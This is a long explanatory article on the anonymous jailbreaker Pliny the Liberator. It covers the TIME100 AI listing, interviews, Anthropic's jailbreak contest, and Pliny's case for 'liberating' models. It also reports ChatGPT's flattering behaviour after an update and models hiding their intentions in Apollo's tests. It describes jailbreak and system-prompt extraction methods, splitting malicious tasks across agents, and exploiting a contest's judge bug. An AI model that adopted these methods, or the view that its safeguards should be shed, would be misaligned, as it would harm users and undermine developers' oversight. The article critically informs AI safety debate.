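# Pliny the Liberator in the press: the TIME100 AI listing, profiles and interviews

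## Who Pliny is and what the TIME100 AI listing recognised

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an anonymous person who gets AI models to produce what their makers trained them to refuse. Pliny posts the results on the social network X, often within hours of a model's release, and calls the practice "liberating" the model. In late August 2025, TIME magazine put Pliny on its annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The list also included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models Pliny attacks.

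Much of what the press has printed about Pliny comes from Pliny, who talks to reporters on condition that they use the pseudonym. It is therefore worth asking whether a journalist checked each claim or only repeated it.

### Refusals, and how people get round them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue the text a user gives it. Without further training, the model will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Companies therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Many also add filters, separate programs that scan the model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. "Guardrails" refers to all these measures.

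Safety training gives a model a tendency, which is weaker than a rule, so the model can depart from its developer's instructions even when nobody is attacking it. In its issue of September 8, TIME (2025) profiled Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. But an update in April 2025 left ChatGPT flattering its users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. It seemed to encourage one user who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which taught it to give pleasing answers despite the written instruction. The company withdrew the update within days.

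A jailbreak is an input that deliberately exploits a similar gap to get an AI model to produce what its maker trained or configured it to refuse. In a harmless example from May 2024, OpenAI's new model GPT-4o would not write explicit song lyrics. Pliny then posted a short text on X, and according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), anyone who pasted it into ChatGPT could get the lyrics, and could also get the model to attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray. The user surrounded the request with other wording that stopped the model from refusing, without breaking into a server or altering the model.

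The term "jailbreaking" comes from phones. VentureBeat's interviewer compared the AI jailbreaking scene to the iPhone owners who, more than a decade earlier, got past Apple's restrictions to install their own apps. The analogy is a little loose, because jailbreaking a phone changes its software, whereas a jailbroken model is unchanged and will refuse the next user who asks in the ordinary way.

What counts as a jailbreak also depends on what the model's maker prohibits, and makers change their rules. Jang told TIME that a pre-release version of ChatGPT had declined to rewrite a simple post for her "no matter how you ask", and that this had "radicalized" her. By March 2025 OpenAI's image generator was accepting themes that the company had previously ruled out. When TIME tried to reproduce some of the more provocative pictures that August, the model refused. A user who gets round such a refusal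 has jailbroken the model in the technical sense, even if the picture harms nobody.

Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to comply with a particular kind of forbidden request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request or across many models. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast page, calls such techniques "skeleton keys" and attributes Pliny's reputation to them. The distinction has since become legally significant. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a US government directive, prompted by a jailbreak, that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch both off for all its customers to comply. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that no one had found a universal one against Mythos.

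Red teaming, another term that causes confusion in the coverage, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's consent. Companies hire people to do this before a release. Pliny calls posting jailbreaks on X "public red teaming", which stretches the term because anyone can post a jailbreak without consent.

### What is public about Pliny

The press has used two names for Pliny. VentureBeat interviewed "Pliny the Prompter" by direct message on X in the spring of 2024 and gave the account as @elder_plinius. By the time of the TIME listing, the name was Pliny the Liberator. When Pliny appeared on Latent Space's podcast in December 2025, the producers altered Pliny's voice to protect Pliny's identity.

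Pliny also started BASI PROMPT1NG, a Discord community where members trade jailbreaking techniques. "BASI" seems to stand for "Benevolent ASI", or benevolent artificial superintelligence. Pliny told VentureBeat that the group hopes to eventually bring this about.

VentureBeat dates its founding to May 2023, which looks too early given what Pliny said in the accompanying interview. Pliny said they had begun jailbreaking language models about nine months before the interview, which would be the late summer of 2023, and had jailbroken nothing before that. Pliny also recalled that the first members used to challenge one another to leak "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own hidden instructions. OpenAI introduced these only in November 2023. The May date could still be right if Pliny misremembered both points.

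The Roman namesake is Pliny the Elder, who lived from AD 23 or 24 to AD 79. He was a lawyer, a naval and army commander and a provincial governor, and he wrote the *Natural History*, a work in thirty-seven volumes that later compilers of encyclopedias took as their model. He died during the eruption of Vesuvius, while trying to rescue people from it. Asked what they saw in him, the modern Pliny listed his curiosity, intelligence, passion and bravery, together with his love of nature and of other people. (They also mentioned that a beer called Pliny the Elder is one of their favourites.)

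Pliny told VentureBeat that Pliny the Elder coined the phrase "Fortune favors the bold" as he sailed towards the volcano. The Roman may well have said it there, but it was already a proverb. Virgil, who died some four decades before Pliny the Elder was born, used a version of it in the *Aeneid*. VentureBeat said it was printing the exchange verbatim and did not correct the claim. The error is minor, but it shows why a question-and-answer interview of this kind, though good evidence of what Pliny said, is rather poor evidence that his claims are true.

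### The entry in TIME

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) sorts the honourees into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. Pliny is among the Thinkers, with the description "Digital jailbreaker" instead of the job title and employer listed for other people on the page.

The printed entry is two sentences long, about 45 words. It introduces Pliny as an "anonymous hacker" with "a penchant for poking holes in billion-dollar AI systems". According to the entry, Pliny makes models misbehave "mere hours after release", has over 100,000 followers on X, and works on jailbreaking approaches with members on Discord. It is signed T.P., for Tharin Pillay, one of the reporters credited on the list. TIME's page *Tharin Pillay* lists the reporter as an editorial fellow supported by the Tarbell Fellowship, which funds journalists who cover AI.

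These claims are modest, and a reader can check most of them. The follower count was public. More than a year earlier, VentureBeat had reported a case in which Pliny jailbroke a model within hours of its launch. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and Pliny posted the jailbreak at 2:29 p.m., about four hours later. One timed case is relevant evidence, but it does not establish a habit. Others have made the stronger claim that Pliny jailbreaks every model within a day, for instance in a personal blog post titled *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, but Pillay did not write that in TIME's printed entry.

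In the print entry, Pillay named no model or company, described no technique, and gave no reason for what Pliny does. The entry also doesn't mention responsible disclosure, the practice of telling the affected company about a flaw and giving it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Pillay came closest to a judgment in the choice of verbs, writing that the models "misbehave", which is how their makers would see it, and then giving "liberate" as Pliny's own term for the same act.

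TIME published longer entries on its website than in the magazine for at least some honourees. The online entry on the US senator Chris Murphy (Billy Perrigo, *TIME100 AI 2025*, August 28, 2025) includes a further quotation from him about companies racing to release "job-killing AGI" (AI that matches people in every area). It also explains how his case for regulation conflicts with the position of OpenAI and the Trump administration. Neither passage appeared in the magazine, so TIME may also have published more about Pliny than the two printed sentences.

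### Influence, expertise and approval

TIME has described its selection method only in outline. TIME (2025) announced that its editors and reporters had spent months researching candidates for the 2025 list and had taken recommendations from industry leaders and "dozens of expert sources". For the previous year's list, staff interviewed their sources and consulted people from the list before it, according to TIME (2024). The 2025 announcement mentions no score or threshold and does not explain individual choices, so nobody outside the magazine can tell who suggested Pliny or why the magazine chose Pliny.

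A place on the list could mean that a person has influence, that they are unusually good at what they do, or that TIME approves of them. People tend to confuse these meanings, and honourees have good reason to. When Climate Change AI (2025), a group that promotes AI for climate work, announced that its co-founder Priya Donti was on the list, it used the magazine's word "influential" and then said the recognition was for "innovative work" and leadership. That may be fair to Donti, but it turns a statement about influence into something close to a prize for merit.

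The TIME100 AI list is presented as a list of influential people, and the evidence of influence in Pliny's entry is their followers and the people on Discord. An audience is a kind of influence, but it doesn't show whether anyone at an AI company did anything differently because of Pliny. There is a little more evidence of that in VentureBeat, which wrote that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o jailbreak, though Pliny told its interviewer that none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. If both are right, OpenAI reacted without solving the problem, which would still be influence of a sort.

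Expertise is harder to judge from the entry. Breaking a model within hours suggests skill, but it could equally suggest weak guardrails, and Pliny named GPT-4o among the easiest models to jailbreak. To tell which, we would need to know how many other people tried in those same hours and how many succeeded. Pillay's two sentences include neither number. The listing is better evidence that TIME's sources regarded Pliny as a leading figure than of how Pliny's skill compares with anyone else's.

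The remaining question is whether the listing implies approval. TIME's best-known title, Person of the Year, is regularly accompanied by a caution that it does not certify good character. The German broadcaster DW (2025) repeated the caution when the magazine gave the 2025 title to "the Architects of AI", pointing out that earlier choices include Stalin and Hitler. But Person of the Year is a separate title with its own history, so the argument applies to the AI list only by analogy, and the list itself provides better evidence.

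TIME lists Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, on the same spread as Pliny. In May 2025 Kaplan decided that the company's latest model, Claude 4, needed stricter safety provisions than its predecessors. His duties included measuring the dangers of new models and enforcing the rules meant to keep them in check. Pliny is listed for getting past the kind of safeguards that Kaplan strengthens, which suggests that a listing does not mean approval.

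TIME could approve of both Kaplan and Pliny without contradiction, because someone who wants strong guardrails should be glad when an outsider finds the holes. Pliny makes much the same case in interviews, but the entry next to Pliny's, also by Pillay, is evidence against reading it into the listing. That entry is on Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In December 2024 Apollo found that models sometimes hid their intentions in test scenarios. Pillay explained that Apollo works with companies and governments to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour. Pillay had about the same space for Pliny, whose work also involves models behaving badly, but did not mention a public benefit or present Pliny as a volunteer safety tester.

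The wider list also suggests that TIME doesn't endorse the views of everyone it includes, since some of those views conflict. Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, wrote in the issue's opening letter that the list also recognises people who warn about AI, including Pope Leo XIV and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Murphy, who accuses the leading AI companies of committing a "fraud" on the public, shares the list with the people who run those companies.

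The listing is not a neutral measurement, though. TIME calls its honourees a community and announced a sponsored dinner in San Francisco to celebrate leaders in AI, featuring people from the list. It also does business with some of the firms concerned. Jacobs mentioned a partnership with OpenAI in his letter, and footnotes in the issue mark companies that have such agreements with TIME or investments from its owner, Marc Benioff, or his company Salesforce. A place on the list confers prestige whatever the editors think of the person, and a pseudonymous hacker probably gains more from it than a chief executive does.

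TIME published its next list, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), on August 27, 2026. Pliny is not among the Leaders or Innovators, but it is unconfirmed whether they kept a place among the Thinkers. Dropping off would not mean much, because only 16 of the 2025 honourees had appeared on an earlier list, so most people stay for a single year.

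## Why Pliny says they jailbreak AI models

Pliny has explained their reasons at length in three interviews. VentureBeat published the first, an exchange of direct messages, in May 2024. The other two are podcasts from December 2025, and the producers of both disguised Pliny's voice. Pliny talks to the host Leo Laporte and the journalists Jeff Jarvis and Mike Elgan in the first 37 minutes of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), recorded on December 10. Latent Space released a 40-minute conversation with Pliny and John V, a member of the same hacker collective, on December 16.

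The transcripts of both podcasts are machine-generated and full of small errors, so quotations from them are approximate. Summaries are less reliable than the transcripts. The Latent Space episode notes describe Pliny as "turning down" a jailbreaking challenge set by Anthropic, but in the recording Pliny describes entering it and getting about halfway.

None of the interviewers pressed Pliny very hard, though VentureBeat asked what Pliny would say to people who think jailbreaking is dangerous or unethical. The podcast hosts mostly agreed with their guest, and Laporte opened by citing a colleague's conclusion that it was pointless even to attempt AI safety. Pliny therefore never had to answer several of the obvious objections, and often the closest thing to a reply is a remark about something else.

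### Defiance and demonstration

When VentureBeat asked why they liked jailbreaking, Pliny first said that they "intensely dislike" being told they can't do something, and that a new jailbreak felt like "a personal victory" over companies with far more money and researchers. This explanation is believable, but it doesn't do much to justify jailbreaking. Someone motivated this way would be just as keen to break a guardrail that protects people as one that merely annoys them, and perhaps keener, since companies defend protective guardrails harder.

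Pliny has never really defended this motive, and by 2025 they had stopped offering it. They told Latent Space that they started out "just prompting and shitposting", then saw a need "and started shouting about it", and were not trying to get rich. They may still have had the same temperament, though, because they also said they took up Anthropic's challenge after people on Twitter called on them to try.

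The second motive is to show the public what models can do. People who only see a model's refusals may underestimate its abilities. But Pliny publishes working methods, which teach readers who want the forbidden output as much as those who want a warning. VentureBeat raised a version of this problem, mentioning AI-generated fakes of Taylor Swift. Pliny replied that "offense is the best defense", and that responsible red teaming offers the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them in time. Pliny also asked whether the user, the model's maker or the model itself was responsible for the fakes, but did not mention the person who publishes the jailbreak.

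Pliny's reply also fits badly with their claim in the same interview that guardrails are close to futile, since patching them would then be mostly futile too. By December 2025, Pliny had a more consistent explanation. They told TWiT that they now call their work "danger research", which means finding out as quickly as possible what models can do, "including the dark stuff", and then reducing the harm in the physical world. Their example was the restrictions on buying pseudoephedrine, a medicine that people use to make methamphetamine.

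The best case for danger research came up on Latent Space. Pliny had found that one jailbroken AI could split a malicious job into pieces so small that other AI agents would each do one without recognising the whole. John V said that Pliny posted about this in December, eleven months before Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in the same way. If so, Pliny understood the danger early. The episode is weaker evidence that publishing helped, because John V also complained that the companies reacted only after the attack, and attackers could read the post as easily as anyone else.

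Pliny told VentureBeat that most organisations recognise this kind of work as "a public service". OpenAI's view seems to have been more mixed. In May 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #168* that OpenAI had permanently banned Pliny. He thought the ban was a mistake, though not undeserved, and expected OpenAI to reverse it.

### Are guardrails fruitless?

In 2024 Pliny called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors", and they made much the same claim on both podcasts. This claim combines the idea that a determined person can break any safeguard with the idea that safeguards achieve nothing. A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Makers of safes, for example, assume that an expert can open any of them, and rate their products by how many minutes that takes.

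Pliny's evidence for the first idea is their own record. When Laporte asked whether there was any AI they could not jailbreak, they answered "Not yet", adding that it had been "day one every time". Pliny argues that companies keep adding images, video, tools and longer inputs, so defenders have more to cover with every release, while an attacker needs only one gap. Few people would dispute the general point. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced a new defence against jailbreaks, concedes that it may not stop every universal jailbreak and that, as far as the company knew, no fully robust model was in production anywhere.

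Pliny supports the second idea by pointing to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They told TWiT that a serious criminal blocked by one company will switch to an open-weight model and retrain it for the job. The block then protects the company's product without making anybody safer.

This is Pliny's best argument, but they acknowledged that it would be "a different story" if the companies were far ahead of the open-weight models. When only the newest closed models can do something, criminals have no open-weight alternative, so a guardrail delays them until the open-weight models catch up. Those new abilities are also the ones people worry about most. The argument also depends on the attacker being able to retrain a model, so it barely applies to casual or impulsive users who give up after a refusal.

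The useful question is therefore how much time and skill an attacker needs to get past a guardrail. Anthropic tried to measure this in early 2025, and Pliny took part.

### Anthropic's challenge

Anthropic's defence consisted of two filters, one for what the user typed and one for what the model wrote. The company started with a list of principles defining which content to allow and which to block. Recipes for mustard were allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas were not. It had its model Claude use the list to write many example requests and answers, translated some of them, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the filters on the results.

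The company first tested a prototype in private. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the result is less impressive because the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

Anthropic then improved the filters and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude. The filters cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a public contest tests the filters against people who try something else when an attempt fails.

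From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new filters. The contest, which offered no prize at first, had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The goal was a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all eight. Claude also graded the answers by comparing each with one from a model without safeguards.

Pliny told Latent Space that they adapted one of their old templates and passed about four levels. The website then failed to show them a new question, so they submitted their previous answer again. The judge accepted it, and they repeated this until they reached the final message. Pliny posted a video and explained what had happened. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* independently reported at the time that a bug had let Pliny and others advance without actually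 jailbreaking the model. Pliny said they were back at level one after Anthropic fixed the bug, announced that its servers showed no winner yet, and invited everyone to keep trying.

Pliny saw little reason to start again. They asked what was in it for them, and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was "farming from the community for free". On February 5 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Pliny said they would take part only if Anthropic released the data. It didn't, and they sat out the paid round.

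Pliny had a reasonable point, since the data could have helped independent researchers and the people defending other models. But a full record of the successful attempts would include detailed answers about chemical weapons. Pliny told Latent Space that a release could come after a delay, and that it was fine to keep a dataset from a "direct enemy", but a delay doesn't make such answers harmless. Publishing only the prompts might have been a compromise, although they would have helped other attackers too.

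Pliny also complained about the judge, which they compared to a skee-ball machine with a broken sensor. Anthropic later admitted that the judge had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, but calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions. The company was checking its own judge, so the figure doesn't rule out Pliny's complaint. In the earlier private test, according to VentureBeat, most participants had targeted the grading rather than the filters, for example by overwhelming the judge with long technical answers.

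One of the podcast's hosts thought that Jan Leike of Anthropic had changed the rules by requiring the same jailbreak for all eight levels. That seems unfair to Leike, since VentureBeat's article on the launch described the requirement. Pliny had a better objection, asking what counts as "one jailbreak" when the questions change and the attack takes several messages. Anthropic evidently found this hard to decide too, because it classified one of the winning entries as borderline.

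Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two days, and one of them, a two-person team, used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. It counted 339 people who had passed at least one level and estimated that they had spent about 3,700 hours in total.

So people did break the safeguard, as Pliny would have predicted, but it is hard to argue that it achieved nothing. Hundreds of people with at least some skill produced one clear universal jailbreak in a week, whereas Pliny had needed about four hours to jailbreak GPT-4o the year before. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 3,700 hours are a total for everyone, most of whom failed, and Anthropic did not publish how long the winners took. The targets also differed. Pliny told TWiT that they like to test a jailbreak by asking for a drug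 recipe, because they can quickly recognise a correct one, while Anthropic wanted eight detailed answers on the one subject its filters covered. A model that failed Pliny's test on its first day could easily pass Anthropic's for most of a week.

The contest also differed from real attacks in two ways that made the attackers' job easier. Participants learned immediately from the judge whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, when normally it could have updated them or investigated suspicious users. But a well-funded group could keep trying for much longer than a week.

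Willison made a different criticism while the contest was still running. He was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The US directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests he was right to worry, since Anthropic described the jailbreak behind it as narrow. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Willison cited, confirmed that the jailbreak was a request to "fix this code".

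Pliny's word "fruitless" is more accurate for computer security, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A filter can hardly block those requests without also blocking a lot of ordinary programming. Filters seem worth having for detailed chemical weapon instructions, which hardly anyone needs.

### Useful answers and free information

Pliny also argues that guardrails block harmless and useful output. In 2024 they gave humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis as examples. On TWiT they described a chemistry professor who ran a non-profit for AI research agents and could no longer use Claude because its filter kept blocking his work. Pliny said they had jailbroken the model to get him the information he needed. Pliny didn't name the professor, so the story is hard to check.

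Anthropic's figures seem to contradict this claim, but both could be right. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Very few of those conversations are likely to have been about professional chemistry, and a filter against chemical weapons will mostly inconvenience chemists. The obvious remedy is to give chemists a less restricted model, but Pliny says that even well-known researchers struggle to get one. That is a good argument for vetted access, but a much weaker one for publishing a jailbreak that works for everyone.

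Pliny also complained on both podcasts that guardrails "lobotomize" models. They told Latent Space that companies which care less about guardrails seem to get better benchmark scores for a model's size, but gave no figures. The complaint may be partly right about safety training, which changes the model. It applies less to separate filters like Anthropic's, which block some inputs and outputs without changing the model.

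Pliny discusses freedom of information in all three interviews. They told TWiT that information "wants to be free and it probably should be in most cases", with perhaps a few exceptions, and objected to companies acting as arbiters of morality. Jarvis compared guardrails to an attempt in 1470s Italy to have the Pope censor printing, which began with a complaint about an edition of Pliny the Elder. Pliny the Liberator called the comparison "a perfect analogy".

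Pliny didn't say what the exceptions were, and a universal jailbreak releases whatever they would keep secret along with everything else. They would presumably answer as they did about methamphetamine, that society should control the materials and not the information. That may work for drugs and some weapons, but it doesn't work for malicious software, which Pliny used as an example of something guardrails can't prevent, because there the information is the weapon.

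In 2025 Pliny added a stronger argument, about system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. Pliny extracts and publishes these prompts. They told TWiT that chatbots are an "exocortex", a kind of external brain, to which a billion people are handing over more and more of their thinking, and that those people should get "an ingredient list". Publishing a system prompt reveals how a company steers the answers its users get. It usually gives away far less dangerous knowledge than a jailbroken answer might, so one can accept this argument and still oppose publishing jailbreaks.

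After listening to the interview, the education writer Stephen Downes (2025) asked in *elder-plinius* whether guardrails censor an AI's users as well as the AI itself. If they do, he wondered, what role should governments, educational institutions and the public have in developing them and making them transparent? Downes takes Pliny's complaint about unaccountable companies seriously, but his question points towards public oversight, whereas Pliny wants the restrictions gone.

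### Freeing the models

Pliny's last motive concerns the models themselves. In 2024 they told VentureBeat that removing the "chains" would make "a future adversarial situation between humans and sentient AI" less likely. In 2025 they gave the idea more prominence but no longer put it as a prediction about conflict. They told Latent Space that liberation was central to their work, that humans and AI would become symbiotic, and that the freedom of each would be reflected in the other. On TWiT they summed up their message as "set him free" and said that "love wins long term", with some chaos on the way.

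This assumes that a model has, or will have, wishes that its guardrails frustrate. Pliny told TWiT about a voice model that "turned on me", saying that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. But they told the story to show how disturbing such conversations can be for the user, not as proof that the model was suffering.

Even if models have wishes, it isn't clear that a jailbreak respects them. Pliny described their technique to Latent Space as "steered chaos", which pushes a model out of its normal patterns, and agreed when a host compared it to giving the model ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink. If someone did this to a person to get an answer the person had refused to give, we wouldn't call it liberation. Pliny also speaks of forming a bond with the model and exploring together, which is the closest they come to answering this objection. But they haven't explained how they would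 tell if a model didn't want to be jailbroken. A jailbreak also leaves the model itself unchanged, so it's hard to see what freedom the model has gained.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Pliny's success. *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours* quotes his January 21, 2025 post on X: "No AI company on Earth can stop Pliny for 24 fucjing hours." He was criticising the companies. If they can't reliably make a chatbot refuse, there is little reason to trust them to control something much more intelligent.

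Anthropic's contest began two weeks after Yudkowsky's post. Its filters lasted well over 24 hours, but Pliny had stopped trying by then, so the contest didn't really test what Yudkowsky wrote. He and Pliny agree that the companies can't control their models. Pliny thinks the companies should stop trying, while Yudkowsky thinks the lack of control is the danger. Jailbreaks show what a model does when a skilled person manipulates it, so they can't settle this disagreement, in which both are also making claims about what a far more capable AI would do on its own.

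## How Pliny describes the work, its funding and its disclosure

In May 2024, about nine months after they started jailbreaking, Pliny told VentureBeat that their skill came from "creativity, pattern-watching, and practice". In December 2025 they told TWiT that they had not really been technical before they started, which they said often surprises people. They were interested in prompting, or wording a request so that a model responds well, and "stumbled" from there into getting past refusals.

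After Pliny left the show, Laporte wondered whether this claim was "disingenuous", because he thought Pliny talked like someone from the hacker community. His co-host pointed to Pliny's use of the slogan "information wants to be free". The slogan is weak evidence, because it is decades old and Pliny had by then spent about two years among hackers. Nobody has really tested the claim, since Laporte didn't ask more about Pliny's background. He said he didn't want to expose them.

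### Getting a feel for a model

With a new model, Pliny starts by trying to "understand how it thinks". They told VentureBeat that they find out whether it will play a role, how it writes poems and songs, whether it can translate or decode text, and what its system prompt might contain. None of this is an attack, and a curious user might do most of it. Pliny is looking for places where the model stops behaving like the polite assistant its makers trained, because its refusals come from that training.

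The rest of the work is mostly trial and error. Pliny told TWiT that it is "very intuitive" and that each reply suggests what to try next. They also use language models to improve their prompts, and they have built a tool that produces variations of a text at the press of a button. The Latent Space episode notes describe the work as 99% intuition and "bonding".

Laporte read out some of the stranger parts of one published prompt and asked whether Pliny knew what worked, and why. Pliny talked about forming bonds with an "alien intelligence" and didn't really answer. A researcher would remove the parts one at a time and count how often each version succeeded. Pliny may do something like this in private, but in interviews they describe a knack, which can produce a working jailbreak without showing the company which weakness to fix.

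Latent Space's notes also distinguish "hard" jailbreaks, which work in a single message, from "soft" ones, which lead the model towards a forbidden answer over several turns. According to the notes, soft jailbreaks were obvious to hackers "years before" academics discovered them. This is doubtful, at least for Pliny, because Microsoft researchers published their paper on the best-known version, Crescendo, in April 2024, only about eight months after Pliny says they began jailbreaking.

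Pliny has a clearer procedure for system prompts. They told TWiT that they extract the text several times in separate chats, and that if it comes out the same each time, it is probably real. This check is sensible because a model would be unlikely to invent the same text repeatedly. It doesn't show that the text is complete, though, since the model could leave out the same passage every time.

### BASI and BT6

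BASI, the Discord community, began with Pliny and "a handful of Twitter friends" who had seen Pliny's early posts. Pliny told VentureBeat that the community's aims included teaching people about prompting and jailbreaking and advancing red teaming research. Latent Space, which spells BASI as "Bossy", calls John V a co-founder with a background in prompt engineering and computer vision. Both accounts can be true if John V was one of the original friends.

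The TWiT interview partly explains why VentureBeat gives an early founding date, May 2023, for Pliny's server. Pliny said in the interview that they threw themselves into AI shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They could therefore have opened a server in May for people interested in prompting and taken up jailbreaking later. But the early contests to leak custom GPTs still point to a later founding date.

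The membership figures also disagree. On December 10, 2025, Laporte told TWiT's listeners that the Discord server had almost 50,000 people, then corrected himself to more than 100,000 members, about 50,000 of them present at the time. Latent Space gave 40,000 in its episode notes six days later, but may have used an old number. Joining a Discord server takes a click or two, so we couldn't infer from even an accurate count how many members jailbreak models.

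VentureBeat's interviewer looked at the server, one of the few parts of Pliny's activities that a reporter has described firsthand. In a channel for adult content, members had posted AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift drinking alcohol. The pictures were fairly tame, but the image generator was supposed to refuse to depict public figures like her. At least some of the activity on the server was for amusement, alongside the research and teaching that Pliny emphasised.

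BT6 is much smaller and more selective. Latent Space describes it as a "white-hat" hacker collective (one that attacks systems to make them safer) with 28 "operators" who joined in two cohorts. Pliny leads it, and John V helps set its direction. The group vets candidates for skill and integrity, and its interests extend to robotics, blockchain and swarms of AI agents. The episode notes don't cover how the group tests integrity or what would get a member expelled.

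BT6 has one definite rule, which the notes give as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested". The notes add that Pliny and John V have turned down work for large companies. Pliny has publicly applied the same rule at least once, refusing to enter the paid round of Anthropic's challenge unless the data was open-sourced.

### Contracts, a grant and a contest

The rule seems to conflict with some of Pliny's other work. They told TWiT that they had done red teaming contracts and had "helped out with some problems" that they couldn't discuss in much detail. Companies usually expect contractors to keep results confidential, so Pliny has presumably sometimes worked on terms that BT6 would reject. This may not be a contradiction, because the rule applies to the group and Pliny could have taken the contracts independently or earlier. Still, "radical transparency", another of the group's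 slogans, evidently doesn't apply to all of its leader's work.

When VentureBeat asked in 2024 how they made a living, Pliny said they did contract work, "including some red teaming", which suggests that red teaming was not their only income. They also said that AI companies had contacted them and were "quite impressed", and that they didn't believe any government or private contractor had tried to buy jailbreaks from them. In 2025 they told TWiT that they occasionally worked part-time for various organisations, "sometimes the labs". Pliny named no clients in either interview, and neither outlet printed a comment from a company that had hired them.

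The press has also reported that Pliny worked for OpenAI and received an unrestricted grant from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It is unclear where either report originated or whether anyone besides Pliny confirmed it. TIME's printed entry mentions neither, and Pliny didn't bring up either in interviews with VentureBeat and TWiT, although both interviews touched on paid work.

Both reports are plausible and would matter if true. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so a grant from him would give Pliny a backer with a financial interest in how people see those companies and their rivals. An unrestricted grant gives the donor less control than a contract would, but a recipient may still hesitate to embarrass someone who might give again. A reader would need to know the grant's amount and date to judge how much this matters.

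Pliny's involvement in HackAPrompt 2.0 is more public. HackAPrompt is a contest to make language models break their instructions, and the second edition had a track under Pliny's name. A contest suits Pliny's principles better than a private contract, because many people can take part and the organisers can publish what they learn. The track shows that the organisers thought Pliny's name would attract entrants, but not whether they paid Pliny.

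### Patches and bans

Pliny claimed that no company had "fully patched" their jailbreaks, but VentureBeat reported that OpenAI patched one. Most of this conflict probably comes from the word "fully". Pliny explained that people sometimes told them a prompt had stopped working, but that a few retries or a couple of changed words would get it working again. Both accounts could therefore be right if the original text no longer worked reliably but the technique behind it did.

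A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt a minute later. A single attempt therefore can't prove whether a company has fixed anything. Success rates over many attempts, before and after the change, would be more informative, but neither Pliny nor VentureBeat gave them.

By December 2025 Pliny was making a slightly weaker claim, telling TWiT that some companies had trained their models on Pliny's own prompts and the resulting answers, which had made those models "a little harder" to jailbreak in one message. Pliny said a bit of tweaking and a few extra steps still worked. They also said, with some surprise, that many techniques remained effective a year after publication, and that an old template with a few changed words could work on a new model from a company they had never dealt with.

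Pliny's list of difficult targets also suggests that some defences work better than others. In 2024 they told VentureBeat that the hardest models to jailbreak were those that accepted only limited kinds of input, such as voice, and those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation. In both cases the difficulty comes mainly from the product around the model rather than from safety training.

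The claims about bans also changed. In May 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat no provider had ever banned them, though they had received their "fair share of warnings". Decrypt later reported an OpenAI ban, and in May 2026 Mowshowitz reported a permanent one, which may have been the same event. Pliny's statement to VentureBeat may still have been true at the time, because a ban could easily have come afterwards.

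The TWiT interview supports this reading. A host asked whether companies ever tried to stop Pliny in advance, as a Las Vegas casino might stop a card counter. The machine-made transcript gives the reply as "I haven't banned pretty quickly a few times", but Pliny almost certainly said "I've been banned", since they went on to say that most companies see the work as free data. If so, Pliny had openly acknowledged several bans by December 2025, months before Mowshowitz's report.

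A ban has limited effect on someone anonymous, who can try to open another account. VentureBeat asked whether Pliny got around bans with new email addresses, and Pliny answered only that they had never been banned. Losing access would still be inconvenient, because Pliny also said they used ChatGPT or Claude in nearly every part of their online life.

### Publishing at once or waiting

Laporte asked Pliny whether they had a responsible disclosure policy. Pliny said they had done "plenty of responsible disclosures" and then moved on to the dangers of lobotomizing models. They didn't say which companies they had warned, how long they waited, or how they decided which jailbreaks to report privately. Private reports leave few traces, so the claim could well be true. In the best-documented case, however, Pliny published the GPT-4o jailbreak about four hours after the launch, which would have given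 OpenAI almost no time to fix it even if Pliny had warned the company first.

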